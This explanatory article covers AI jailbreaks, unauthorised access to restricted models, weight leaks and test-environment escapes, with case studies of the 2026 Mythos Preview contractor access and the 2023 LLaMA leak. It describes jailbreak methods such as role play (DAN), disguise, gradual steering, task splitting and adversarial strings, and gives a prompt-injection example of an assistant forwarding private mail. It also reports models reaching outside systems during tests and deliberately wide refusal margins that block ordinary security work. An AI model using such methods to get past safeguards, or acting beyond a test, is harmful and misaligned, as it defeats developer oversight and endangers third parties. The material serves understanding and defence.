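# AI jailbreaks and the escape of restricted models: what the terms mean and how incidents are assessed

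## What jailbreak, leak and escape mean

An AI jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that its safeguards fail and it does something its developer meant to prevent. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and computer code in response to typed requests, or prompts. In a typical case, a chatbot refuses to write malicious software when asked directly, then writes it when the same user presents the request as part of a story. Journalists often also use "jailbreak" when outsiders log in to a model that the developer had reserved for a few partners, when somebody copies a model's files, or when a model under test reaches computers outside the test. These events differ in who acts and, more importantly, in whether the developer can still stop what follows.

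The term "jailbreak" came to AI from phones. When Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, it allowed only software it chose, and owners called removing that restriction jailbreaking. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began trading prompts meant to remove a chatbot's restrictions in a similar way. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which tried to make ChatGPT ignore its safety rules. By 2024 such prompts were common enough for a paper on them to appear at a large academic conference on computer security, and later work on defences, such as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), cites it.

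Current definitions of a jailbreak agree on the core. According to *Explained*, by the Business Standard reporter Kumari, Microsoft's security researchers define a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail, with consequences that depend on what those safeguards were meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses nearly the same wording and treats "bypass" as a synonym. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, gives a formal definition. The attacker takes a harmful request $P_{harm}$ that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a new prompt, $P_j = T(P_{harm})$, which the model answers with a response $R$. A human or automatic judge then compares $R$ with the original request and returns true if the response fulfils it and false if it does not. The judge does not look at the transformed prompt, because the transformation may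 have hidden the attacker's intent.

Under this definition, a model has not been jailbroken if it plays along with a disguised request but gives a useless answer, or if it does something it would have done for anyone. The result is also binary and doesn't measure how much harm the answer could do, which led to much of the later disagreement over the word.

### The layers of safeguards

Safeguards are everything a developer does to stop harmful use of a model. Anthropic describes four layers of safeguards around Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. They are refusal training, classifiers, access controls and monitoring.

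In refusal training, the developer adjusts the model itself until it declines certain kinds of request, such as a request for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). A classifier is a smaller, separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful. If someone asks Fable 5 for a chain of software exploits (code or methods that use a flaw, or vulnerability, in software), a classifier stops the request and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Access controls determine who may use what. An individual researcher who wants GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, needs an invitation, an identity check and a physical security key, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*. Monitoring catches misuse that the other layers miss. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable customers for 30 days so that its staff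 can study successful attacks and shut them down.

The layers work together. For instance, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, says the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk. OpenAI is also developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals while it writes and can cut off an answer midway.

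Developers' own tests suggest that each layer helps but none stops every attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Kumari reports that when Anthropic tested its classifiers against 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the share of successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. Both companies measured these figures on their own test sets, and a person who means harm will try more than once.

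Cybersecurity requests are especially hard to classify because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Anthropic sorts these requests into four groups. Ransomware and other malicious software are prohibited. Penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and exploit development are high-risk dual use, since professionals do them daily and criminals do them too. Finding flaws that other tools already find is low-risk dual use, and debugging is benign. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block the first two groups, and they also deliberately block a large fraction of the third. Anthropic calls this a safety margin: the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still gets help only with harmless tasks. As a result, the model also refuses people doing ordinary work, and Anthropic made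 the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far past this margin they reach. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked but that lies inside the margin. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few behaviours, which may be harmful. A universal jailbreak, the most worrying kind, is one technique that unblocks a whole class of blocked behaviours. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the safety non-profit FAR.AI, use almost the same test in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). They call a jailbreak universal if it consistently breaks through safeguards across a wide variety of harmful queries. They report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques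 that anyone can look up.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies greatly. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models in July 2026 for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The attacks failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Less than a week later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A single model's resistance can also vary by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a FAR.AI talk, the speaker says the team took about five hours to break one model on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes such gains in resistance to companies' targeted investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models.

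Most of these results come from red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, it had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms red-team the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. But the company says that full robustness is probably impossible for any model.

### Why a model's refusals give way

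Jailbreaks work partly because of how developers build these systems. They first train a model on a vast amount of text, then train it to follow instructions, and then train it to refuse some of them. All of this training adjusts the same set of numbers, and the model contains no separate set of rules that a request must pass. A refusal is a learned response to requests that resemble the ones in training, and safety training cannot cover every way of framing a request. Training to be helpful, meanwhile, affects the response to nearly everything a user types. The AI company Ultralytics, in Kumari's account, attributes the weakness to this conflict between helpfulness and safety, and IBM's *AI jailbreak* likewise points to the training that makes chatbots helpful and responsive to context. Responses also vary by chance, so an attempt that fails once can succeed when someone repeats the same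 prompt.

Known jailbreak techniques fall into a few families. In role play, the user asks the model to speak as a character, researcher or security expert to whom the usual limits do not apply, and the model gives the harmful content as part of the fiction. DAN is an example. Disguise means making the same request in coded language, odd spellings or translation, which the model can still understand but which no longer resembles anything it learned to refuse. In gradual steering, the user starts with innocent questions and goes a little further in each exchange, so that no single step looks like much of a departure from the last. In 2024 Microsoft described a method of this kind, called Crescendo, and said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

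Splitting a task exploits a different weakness. The user cuts a forbidden job into pieces that each look like ordinary work, then combines the answers outside the model. A safeguard that checks one request or even one conversation at a time has little evidence of the whole job, which may be one reason why OpenAI says it has worked on how Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also lists attempts to override the model's instructions directly. According to Kumari, some attackers fill the model's context with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, while others add strings of characters that confuse the safety training and may mean nothing to a human reader. A 2023 paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed that a computer can search for such strings automatically.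 The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wondered in June whether Anthropic had ever dealt with that class of attack, and thought its work on classifiers was relevant.

Classifiers make these techniques harder to use because they operate outside the conversation. Even if a user coaxes the model into a role, the classifier still checks the model's inputs and outputs. But disguising or splitting a request can also defeat a classifier, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes trick its classifiers with unusual prompts.

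### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Reports often mix up jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads and the model follows them. The user in a jailbreak wants the forbidden result, whereas the user in a prompt injection is usually the victim. For example, someone asks an AI assistant to summarise their inbox, and the assistant forwards private messages to a stranger. The glossary entry *Jailbreak (LLM)* says that an injection hijacks the application's instructions, while a jailbreak targets the model's own training to refuse.

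Jailbreaks and injection call for different defences. In an article for the programming site Real Python, Pozo Ramos recommends defending against jailbreaks by screening what users type and slowing down accounts that keep probing the limits. For injection, he recommends separating instructions from outside content, checking where that content came from and giving the model only the privileges its task needs. OpenAI accordingly reports Astra's resistance to each attack separately.

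Success rates for injection vary widely between models. The security firm Gray Swan tests models with up to 15 attacks each. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the firm's results from late 2026, when injection succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia's model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the developer, but an outside firm that does so must itself supply any protection the model lacks.

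### Four events under one word

Control of the weights is also what best separates the four events that the word "jailbreak" tends to swallow.

| Event | Who acts | Where the model is afterwards | Do its safeguards still work? | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A user, often with an ordinary account | On the developer's or a partner's servers, as before | In part: the technique gets past some layers, and others may still catch it | Yes, by closing the account, blocking the technique or switching the model off |
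| Unauthorised access | Someone whom the developer did not admit | On the developer's or a partner's servers, as before | Access control has failed; the other layers still run, though a restricted model may have fewer of them | Yes, once somebody notices |
| Leak | Whoever copies the weights or passes them on | On machines outside the developer's control, as well as on its own | No, apart from refusal training, which the new holder can undo | No |
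| Test-environment escape | The model, during a test | Usually still on the developer's servers, while its actions reach other people's systems | The isolation has failed; the developer may have switched other layers off for the test | Yes, by stopping the test, though damage outside remains |

Unauthorised access is the use of a restricted model, on the developer's or a partner's systems, by people who were not approved to use it. As with a jailbreak, the model has not moved, and a company that hosts its own model can always turn it off. Anthropic did this in June 2026, cutting off every Fable 5 customer because a US government order left it no time to sort users by nationality.

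A leak occurs when a copy of the weights leaves the control of the developer or of those the developer gave them to. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring all run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect the leaked copy. Refusal training is part of the weights, so the copy keeps it, but the new holder can remove it by training the model further. People already do this with open-weight models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a complaint from security researchers that attackers use such models with the guardrails removed.

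Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, falls between a jailbreak and a leak. It copies part of the original model's ability without copying its weights. The copier needs only an account, which the developer can close, but closing it doesn't remove the new model from the copier's machines.

In a test-environment escape, a model reaches outside systems from a test meant to be closed off, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI code repository Hugging Face in July 2026. This can happen without an outsider prompting the model maliciously or stealing anything. OpenAI's plans for Astra separate such escapes from misuse, with one set of protections against malicious users and another against the model taking unauthorised actions when no malicious user is present. The second set matters as much inside the company as outside it, because developers often switch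 off the usual safeguards when testing a dangerous ability, to see its full extent.

One incident can involve several of these events. An outsider with a stolen login may still need a jailbreak to get past the model's refusals, and a model that escaped its test environment and copied its own weights to another machine would also have caused a leak. A jailbreak alone does not mean that anyone has broken into a company or taken its data. Its consequences depend on what the model can do and which systems it can access; a chatbot with no connection to other systems can only produce text.

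### Why developers restrict a model

An access-restricted model is available only to chosen users, through accounts that the developer controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic became the first AI company to hold back a new model in this way, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to a hand-picked group of technology and security companies because of the model's hacking ability.

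In September 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging dangerous abilities. A model meets that threshold if it can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra chained together flaws in a hardened browser so that opening a single file let it run commands on the underlying computer. It also used two unknown flaws during a test in which it was asked only for exploits of known ones.

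OpenAI did not want the model to refuse all such work, because the same ability finds flaws that defenders can repair. Fortune (2026) reports that the company aims to help firms prevent attacks without empowering attackers, and that it counts on cyber defence for revenue, which gives it a motive to sell the ability as well as guard it. OpenAI therefore gave users different levels of access. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general release helps with code review and patching but declines to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. A small group of testers got the advanced features first, with more defenders to follow through an access programme called Daybreak. The Next Web reports that admission depends on identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations.

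Some evidence supports the defensive case. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that Poland's national response team used the company's models to help find six flaws in the software of a widely sold brand of network router, and that the manufacturer has since fixed them. OpenAI has an interest in publicising such cases, but the fixes are public, and the Polish team confirmed that they stopped attacks it had seen. The researchers who complain about Daybreak use the same facts to make the opposite point, that checks which slow honest defenders do nothing to stop attackers who run unguarded open-weight models at home.

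How much someone gains by jailbreaking the public version of a model depends on how the developer made the restricted one. Fable 5 and Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 share the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards, so a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could in principle give anyone much of what Mythos 5 offers its approved users. By contrast, OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber, which it released to a limited group in November 2026, beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. If so, someone who bypassed all of Astra's safeguards would still have a weaker tool for most cyber tasks.

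### The dispute over what counts

Under the *SoK* definition, a jailbreak is any answer that fulfils a request the model would normally refuse. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) used the word similarly broadly in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. A well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had posted screenshots of Fable 5 answering questions on sensitive subjects, and Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's position that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic regards talking a model out of a refusal as an old weakness of nearly every language model, and one that leaves the classifiers running.

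The strict reading is based on capability gain, also called uplift, which is what an attacker can do with the jailbroken or stolen model that available tools would not allow. If a search engine gives the same answer, a developer sees little reason for alarm. The strict reading also has a practical basis. No one knows how to stop every narrow jailbreak, so recalling a model over each one would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic leaves some successes out of its cyber scheme, including getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. It excludes this case because it sees no cybersecurity risk in it and publishes those instructions itself.

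That last exclusion seems hard to dispute. Researchers have better grounds for resisting the rest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a narrow jailbreak aimed at a high-risk field can be dangerous without being universal. They also object to developers grading the reports they receive, often by unpublished rules, because a company that boasts of surviving outside red-teaming embarrasses itself each time it admits a serious failure. A broad definition has the advantage that outsiders can apply it, however severe the case. They can see whether a model answered a request it normally refuses, but judging uplift takes expert knowledge and a comparison with other tools, and usually only the developer has both.

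The gap is narrower than the June exchange made it look. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* says that vendors typically count only a complete and reliable bypass of every filter, but Anthropic did not go that far. By the end of June, Anthropic was writing of "minor" jailbreaks and put those reported for Fable 5 up to then in that class. The industry has also moved towards accepting that a finding can be both a jailbreak and trivial. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a rating scheme that gives a score of zero to a jailbreak that adds nothing to available tools, though Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, notes that zero does not mean harmless. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed an earlier draft of such a scale from Anthropic, but they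 want an independent body to do the scoring, because a developer that applies a shared scale itself still decides which findings are trivial.

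## Claude Mythos Preview, reached through a contractor in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public, and gave access to about 50 organisations instead. A handful of people to whom Anthropic had not given access say they began using it the same day. They do not seem to have needed a jailbreak. Some journalists called this a leak, as in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but nobody has reported that a copy of the weights left Anthropic's control. The incident was unauthorised access, and most of what the public knows about it comes from one anonymous person.

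### What the model could do and who was meant to have it

Anthropic built Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes its skill at cybersecurity to its skill with code in general, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find the flaws in it. The company says the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about). According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), these included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write the exploits. In one case it chained four browser flaws to get out of the two sandboxes (sealed-off areas) that keep a web page away from the rest of a computer. In another, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it overnight for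 a way to run commands on someone else's machine and had a working exploit when they woke up. The second case is more worrying for misuse because it suggests that the model could give this ability to people who lack it.

Those examples are Anthropic's own, but outsiders have confirmed some of the model's abilities. Mozilla said it used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack in several of its attempts when Britain's AI Security Institute tested it. Human professionals would need days for the same task. But Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival company OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*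 notes that some older models can find many of the same bugs, though more slowly and perhaps less well.

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, a programme to let defenders use the model before attackers had anything similar. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's reasoning that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the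 programme. Participants reached the model over the internet, through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Unauthorised use reportedly began on 7 April, but a few approved customers had the model before then. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post about whether the company followed its own safety policy, quotes Anthropic on an earlier release to "a small set of external customers".

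In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Glasswing was therefore meant to give defenders a temporary head start, which affects how much harm a breach of the project could do.

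### How the group got in

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, first reported the access. Its source, a person familiar with the matter, asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal and supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. The group belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, partly by running bots that search badly secured websites for details developers have left there.

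The group needed the model's online location and an account that could use it. They relied on a breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers train their models, for the location. Tom's Hardware reports that hackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Bloomberg's source said the stolen material revealed the format Anthropic uses for its models' online locations. The group used that format to make an educated guess at where Mythos Preview was.

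Guessing a model's address should not be enough to use it without permission. The permission came from one member's work. According to the Bloomberg passages in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, this person had evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor for another company, which had given them access to Anthropic models and evaluation software. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons. If the account is accurate, Anthropic's or the vendor's systems probably checked that the person could use Anthropic models for evaluation but not whether they could use this one. Neither company has confirmed that, and the fault could be different.

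Later retellings describe the contractor's role differently. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026), by a company that sells AI security products, says that attackers used stolen contractor credentials. heise online's *Anthropic's dangerous AI Mythos* says that one person posed as an employee of a service provider. In Bloomberg's version, the person was a real contractor who had permission. Bloomberg spoke to the source, so its version deserves more weight. The difference affects the remedy, because a second login check can stop somebody with a stolen password but not a contractor logging in as themselves. Stopping the contractor requires separate permission for each model and somebody who notices when an account uses a model outside its job.

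The route also seems to have bypassed Glasswing's vetting. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic works with a small number of outside vendors to develop its models. These vendors are suppliers rather than customers like the Glasswing partners. AI companies commonly hire contractors to test models, so a developer that gave no customers access could still have this weakness. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) concludes that the group used ordinary, well-known techniques and that vendors and contractors are a persistent risk.

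### What Anthropic confirmed and what the group claimed

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its "third-party vendor environments", and it confirmed the investigation to CBS News on 22 April. It said it had so far detected no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems, but it did not deny the access. The other details of the incident come from the group, as reported by Bloomberg.

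| Point | What Anthropic said | What the group told Bloomberg | What others have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders used the model | It was investigating a report of this | Yes, regularly | Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration |
| When it began | No public statement | 7 April, the day of the announcement | Nothing published |
| Route | A vendor's environment | A contractor's permission and a guessed location | Nothing published; the vendor remains unnamed |
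| What they did with it | No public statement | Simple tasks such as building websites, and no cybersecurity prompts | Nothing published |
| Other models | No public statement | The group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models | Nothing published |
| Spread beyond the vendor | No evidence of it so far | No claim reported | Nothing published |

The demonstration is good evidence that the source could use the model while the reporter watched. It is weaker evidence for the start date, and it can't show what the group had done in the previous two weeks. The claim that nobody used the model for hacking comes from people with an obvious interest in making it. They also told Bloomberg that they kept to harmless tasks partly to avoid detection by Anthropic. That motive makes the claim a little more believable because it doesn't depend on the group's good intentions, but it also means they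 were hiding their activity from Anthropic.

Press coverage up to December 2026 contains no later finding from Anthropic, the vendor or a government. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said that each new organisation would first have to meet its security requirements, but it did not mention the incident. Jungco reports that the Reserve Bank of Australia was working with regulators to assess what the incident meant for the financial system, but no public assessment followed. Anthropic may have finished its investigation and told the people affected privately.

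Anthropic has published more about other incidents. In July, it disclosed that its models had reached real-world systems during security tests. It attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). By September, it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four such tests, all built by the same outside partner, according to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). These were escapes from test environments, not break-ins by outsiders, but the disclosures show that the company can search its records on a large scale and publish the result.

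### What an assessor would need to find out

To judge an incident like this, an assessor has to establish who got in, how long they had access, which safeguards were running, what the logs show, whether the weights were exposed and whether the developer has closed off the access. Only some of these questions have been answered for the April incident, and only in part.

Bloomberg described a small group but did not say how many of its members used the model. If several people shared the contractor's account, a list of accounts would show only one user, so an assessor would have to compare login locations, devices and times of use. The assessor would also have to check whether anyone else with the same kind of permission had reached the model. The group came to light because one member talked to a journalist, which a spy or a criminal would be unlikely to do.

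The group's account implies that it had access for at least two weeks, from 7 April to Bloomberg's report on 21 April. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. If the group could also use other unreleased models, the fault may be older than Mythos Preview, and the assessor should count from the day the contractor's account could first open a model outside its assigned work. When Anthropic noticed also matters. Its statement referred to "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it learned of the access from Bloomberg, though it may already have known.

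**Safeguards in force.** PointGuard AI notes that Anthropic has never described the login controls, usage limits or restrictions on the model in the vendor's environment. The restrictions may have been light. In June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally. The programme's approved users also needed the model to find flaws and test exploits, so it could not refuse all such work. Outsiders who reached the same version might have met fewer refusals than an ordinary Claude customer would. But a vendor's evaluation copy could have had different settings, and nothing published describes them.

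If anyone kept logs of the prompts, they could settle most of the dispute about misuse by showing whether anyone asked for exploits. Some businesses use AI services on the condition that the provider stores none of their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic introduced in September to combine this arrangement with automated monitoring for misuse. The terms of the April vendor's agreement with Anthropic are unknown. Monitoring only for dangerous requests would also have missed this group, because building websites looks innocent. To detect them, someone would have had to ask why this account was using this model.

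Nothing suggests that the model's weights were exposed. The group sent requests to a running model and received answers, which does not expose the weights. Anthropic said it had detected no compromise of its own systems, which is consistent with this, although in April it did not mention the weights specifically. Distillation is also unlikely, because doing it on a useful scale takes far more answers than a handful of people building simple websites would have collected.

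Anthropic has not said publicly that the access is closed. It can act quickly when it knows whom to cut off. According to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, the White House later told Anthropic to remove the South Korean company SK Telecom from Glasswing over alleged links to China, which the company denies, and Anthropic did so right away. Closing the April route would take more than disabling one account, because other contractors may have had the same permission and anyone who holds the Mercor data can make the same guess about the next model's location.

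Anthropic gave fuller answers about an incident in October. Researchers at Cathedral, an outside group, used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Anthropic said the researchers had reached some data in its sales, human resources and IT systems, but not customers' conversations with Claude or the model weights. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) adds that Anthropic's monitoring had caught some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and that the company closed the access that day. These are still the company's own claims, but they are specific enough to check.

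### A minor incident or a failure of restricted release

The case for calling the incident minor rests on its known consequences. A few hobbyists used the model for some weeks and built websites with it. They say they attacked nobody, and no one has linked a cyberattack to them. Anthropic still held the model and could switch it off. Anthropic also expected rivals to catch up within a year, so Glasswing could not have kept such capabilities exclusive for long. Even The Next Web, which was critical of the company, judged that the access undermined the logic of a head start for defenders "without entirely defeating it".

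Hart (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, found no good excuse for letting outsiders into a model that Anthropic calls too dangerous for the public. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) noted in its headline that the group got access before the US government's civilian cyber defence agency. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) argued that either Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic claims, in which case the lapse was colossal and foreign intelligence agencies may also have got in, or the lapse was no big deal and Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

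Harmless people can get access to a dangerous model, so the group's good behaviour doesn't show that the model was safe. The danger posed by the model has to be judged separately from the danger posed by these particular users. The incident was probably minor in its outcome, but it was a serious failure of control because, as far as anyone knows, only the group's own choice kept it from asking for exploits.

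PointGuard AI's severity score for the incident partly measures embarrassment. The company gave a provisional 7.9 out of 10, with a quarter of the total for business impact, which it justified partly by worldwide press coverage and Anthropic's reputation. Two days after Bloomberg's report, it wrote that new coverage had raised the severity, while also saying that nothing had changed about how the model was accessed.

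It is harder to say how far the incident counts against restricted release in general. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He was also sure that China already had the model. His first point is plausible, but the group reported a different route, through a supplier. He offered no evidence for the second beyond how easily the Discord group got in, which depended on one member already holding a contractor's permission. An intelligence agency could recruit or place such a person, but the April incident does not establish that any agency did.

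Other critics thought that Glasswing was too small. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argued that fifty companies, however well chosen, cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community, and that a private company was deciding alone whose systems to protect first. Anthropic has difficulty answering both complaints because every organisation it adds brings more defenders but also more accounts to guard. It evidently still thinks the arrangement is worthwhile, since it has released later models in the line only to vetted organisations, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows. Partners found and fixed flaws, and the April access did not undo that benefit.

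The arrangement gets harder to defend as it grows. In August, after AI models had escaped closed tests in several incidents, Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky hacky* asked whether the companies renting Mythos keep it isolated from the internet, and complained that the industry lacks the tools to monitor such models. Anthropic estimates that, in the long term, hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Vetting alone cannot secure access at that scale, since one contractor was enough to get past it when there were about fifty partners.

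## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the copying of models

In March 2023, a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its language model LLaMA with approved researchers, somebody put them online for anyone to download. Vice called it the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta could not shut out people who had downloaded the weights, whereas Anthropic could still shut out those who got into Mythos Preview through a contractor, because they never held the model itself. Four months after the leak, Meta released the next version of LLaMA to the public for free.

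### From approved researchers to a public download

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It let researchers download the weights if it approved their application, and it barred commercial use. OpenAI and Google kept their best models on their own servers and let people send requests through a website or an API, which lets other software use a model. CyberScoop reports that Meta judged applications case by case and described the release as a way of "further democratizing access" to AI research.

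On Friday 3 March, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent link to the files. People using a torrent download pieces of a file from one another, so a company cannot remove the file by shutting down one server. More torrents soon followed. Someone also filed a request on Meta's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, asking the company to add the link there.

Futurism's *Loose Lips* inferred that the leak most likely came from someone with early access. This is a reasonable guess, since only approved people were supposed to have the files, though someone could also have stolen them from an approved researcher's computer. The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, which its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed on an overenthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already sent the files to outsiders, so better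 protection of its own servers would not have prevented the leak.

### Meta's response and the senators' letter

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that it stood by its approach of sharing models with researchers.

On 6 June Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had protected the release so lightly that it should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, what risks it had assessed before the release, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers. They also asked for evidence of any effort to trace the copies, such as takedown notices. They still accepted that open access to models helps outsiders find flaws and keeps a few companies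 from dominating the field.

The senators set a deadline of 15 June. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but told his staff that Meta remained committed to an open approach to research. Later that month VentureBeat reported that Meta was planning a version for commercial use despite the inquiry. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Oremus and Nix (*Meta has its own ideas about AI regulation*, 2023) that the company "obviously" hadn't meant the whole model to become public, and that the experiments the leak had set off should give people confidence in open innovation. In July Meta released Llama 2, whose weights most people and businesses could download if they accepted its licence.

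Meta came closest to answering the senators in public that September, when its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, appeared before a different Senate committee. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, he said Meta had reserved the first LLaMA for vetted academics partly to learn what people would use it for. For Llama 2, he said, Meta had removed the most toxic material from the training text. A team separate from the model's designers had then spent thousands of hours trying to make it produce dangerous content. Meta had also let hackers attack the model at the DEF CON security conference and offered rewards for finding weaknesses.

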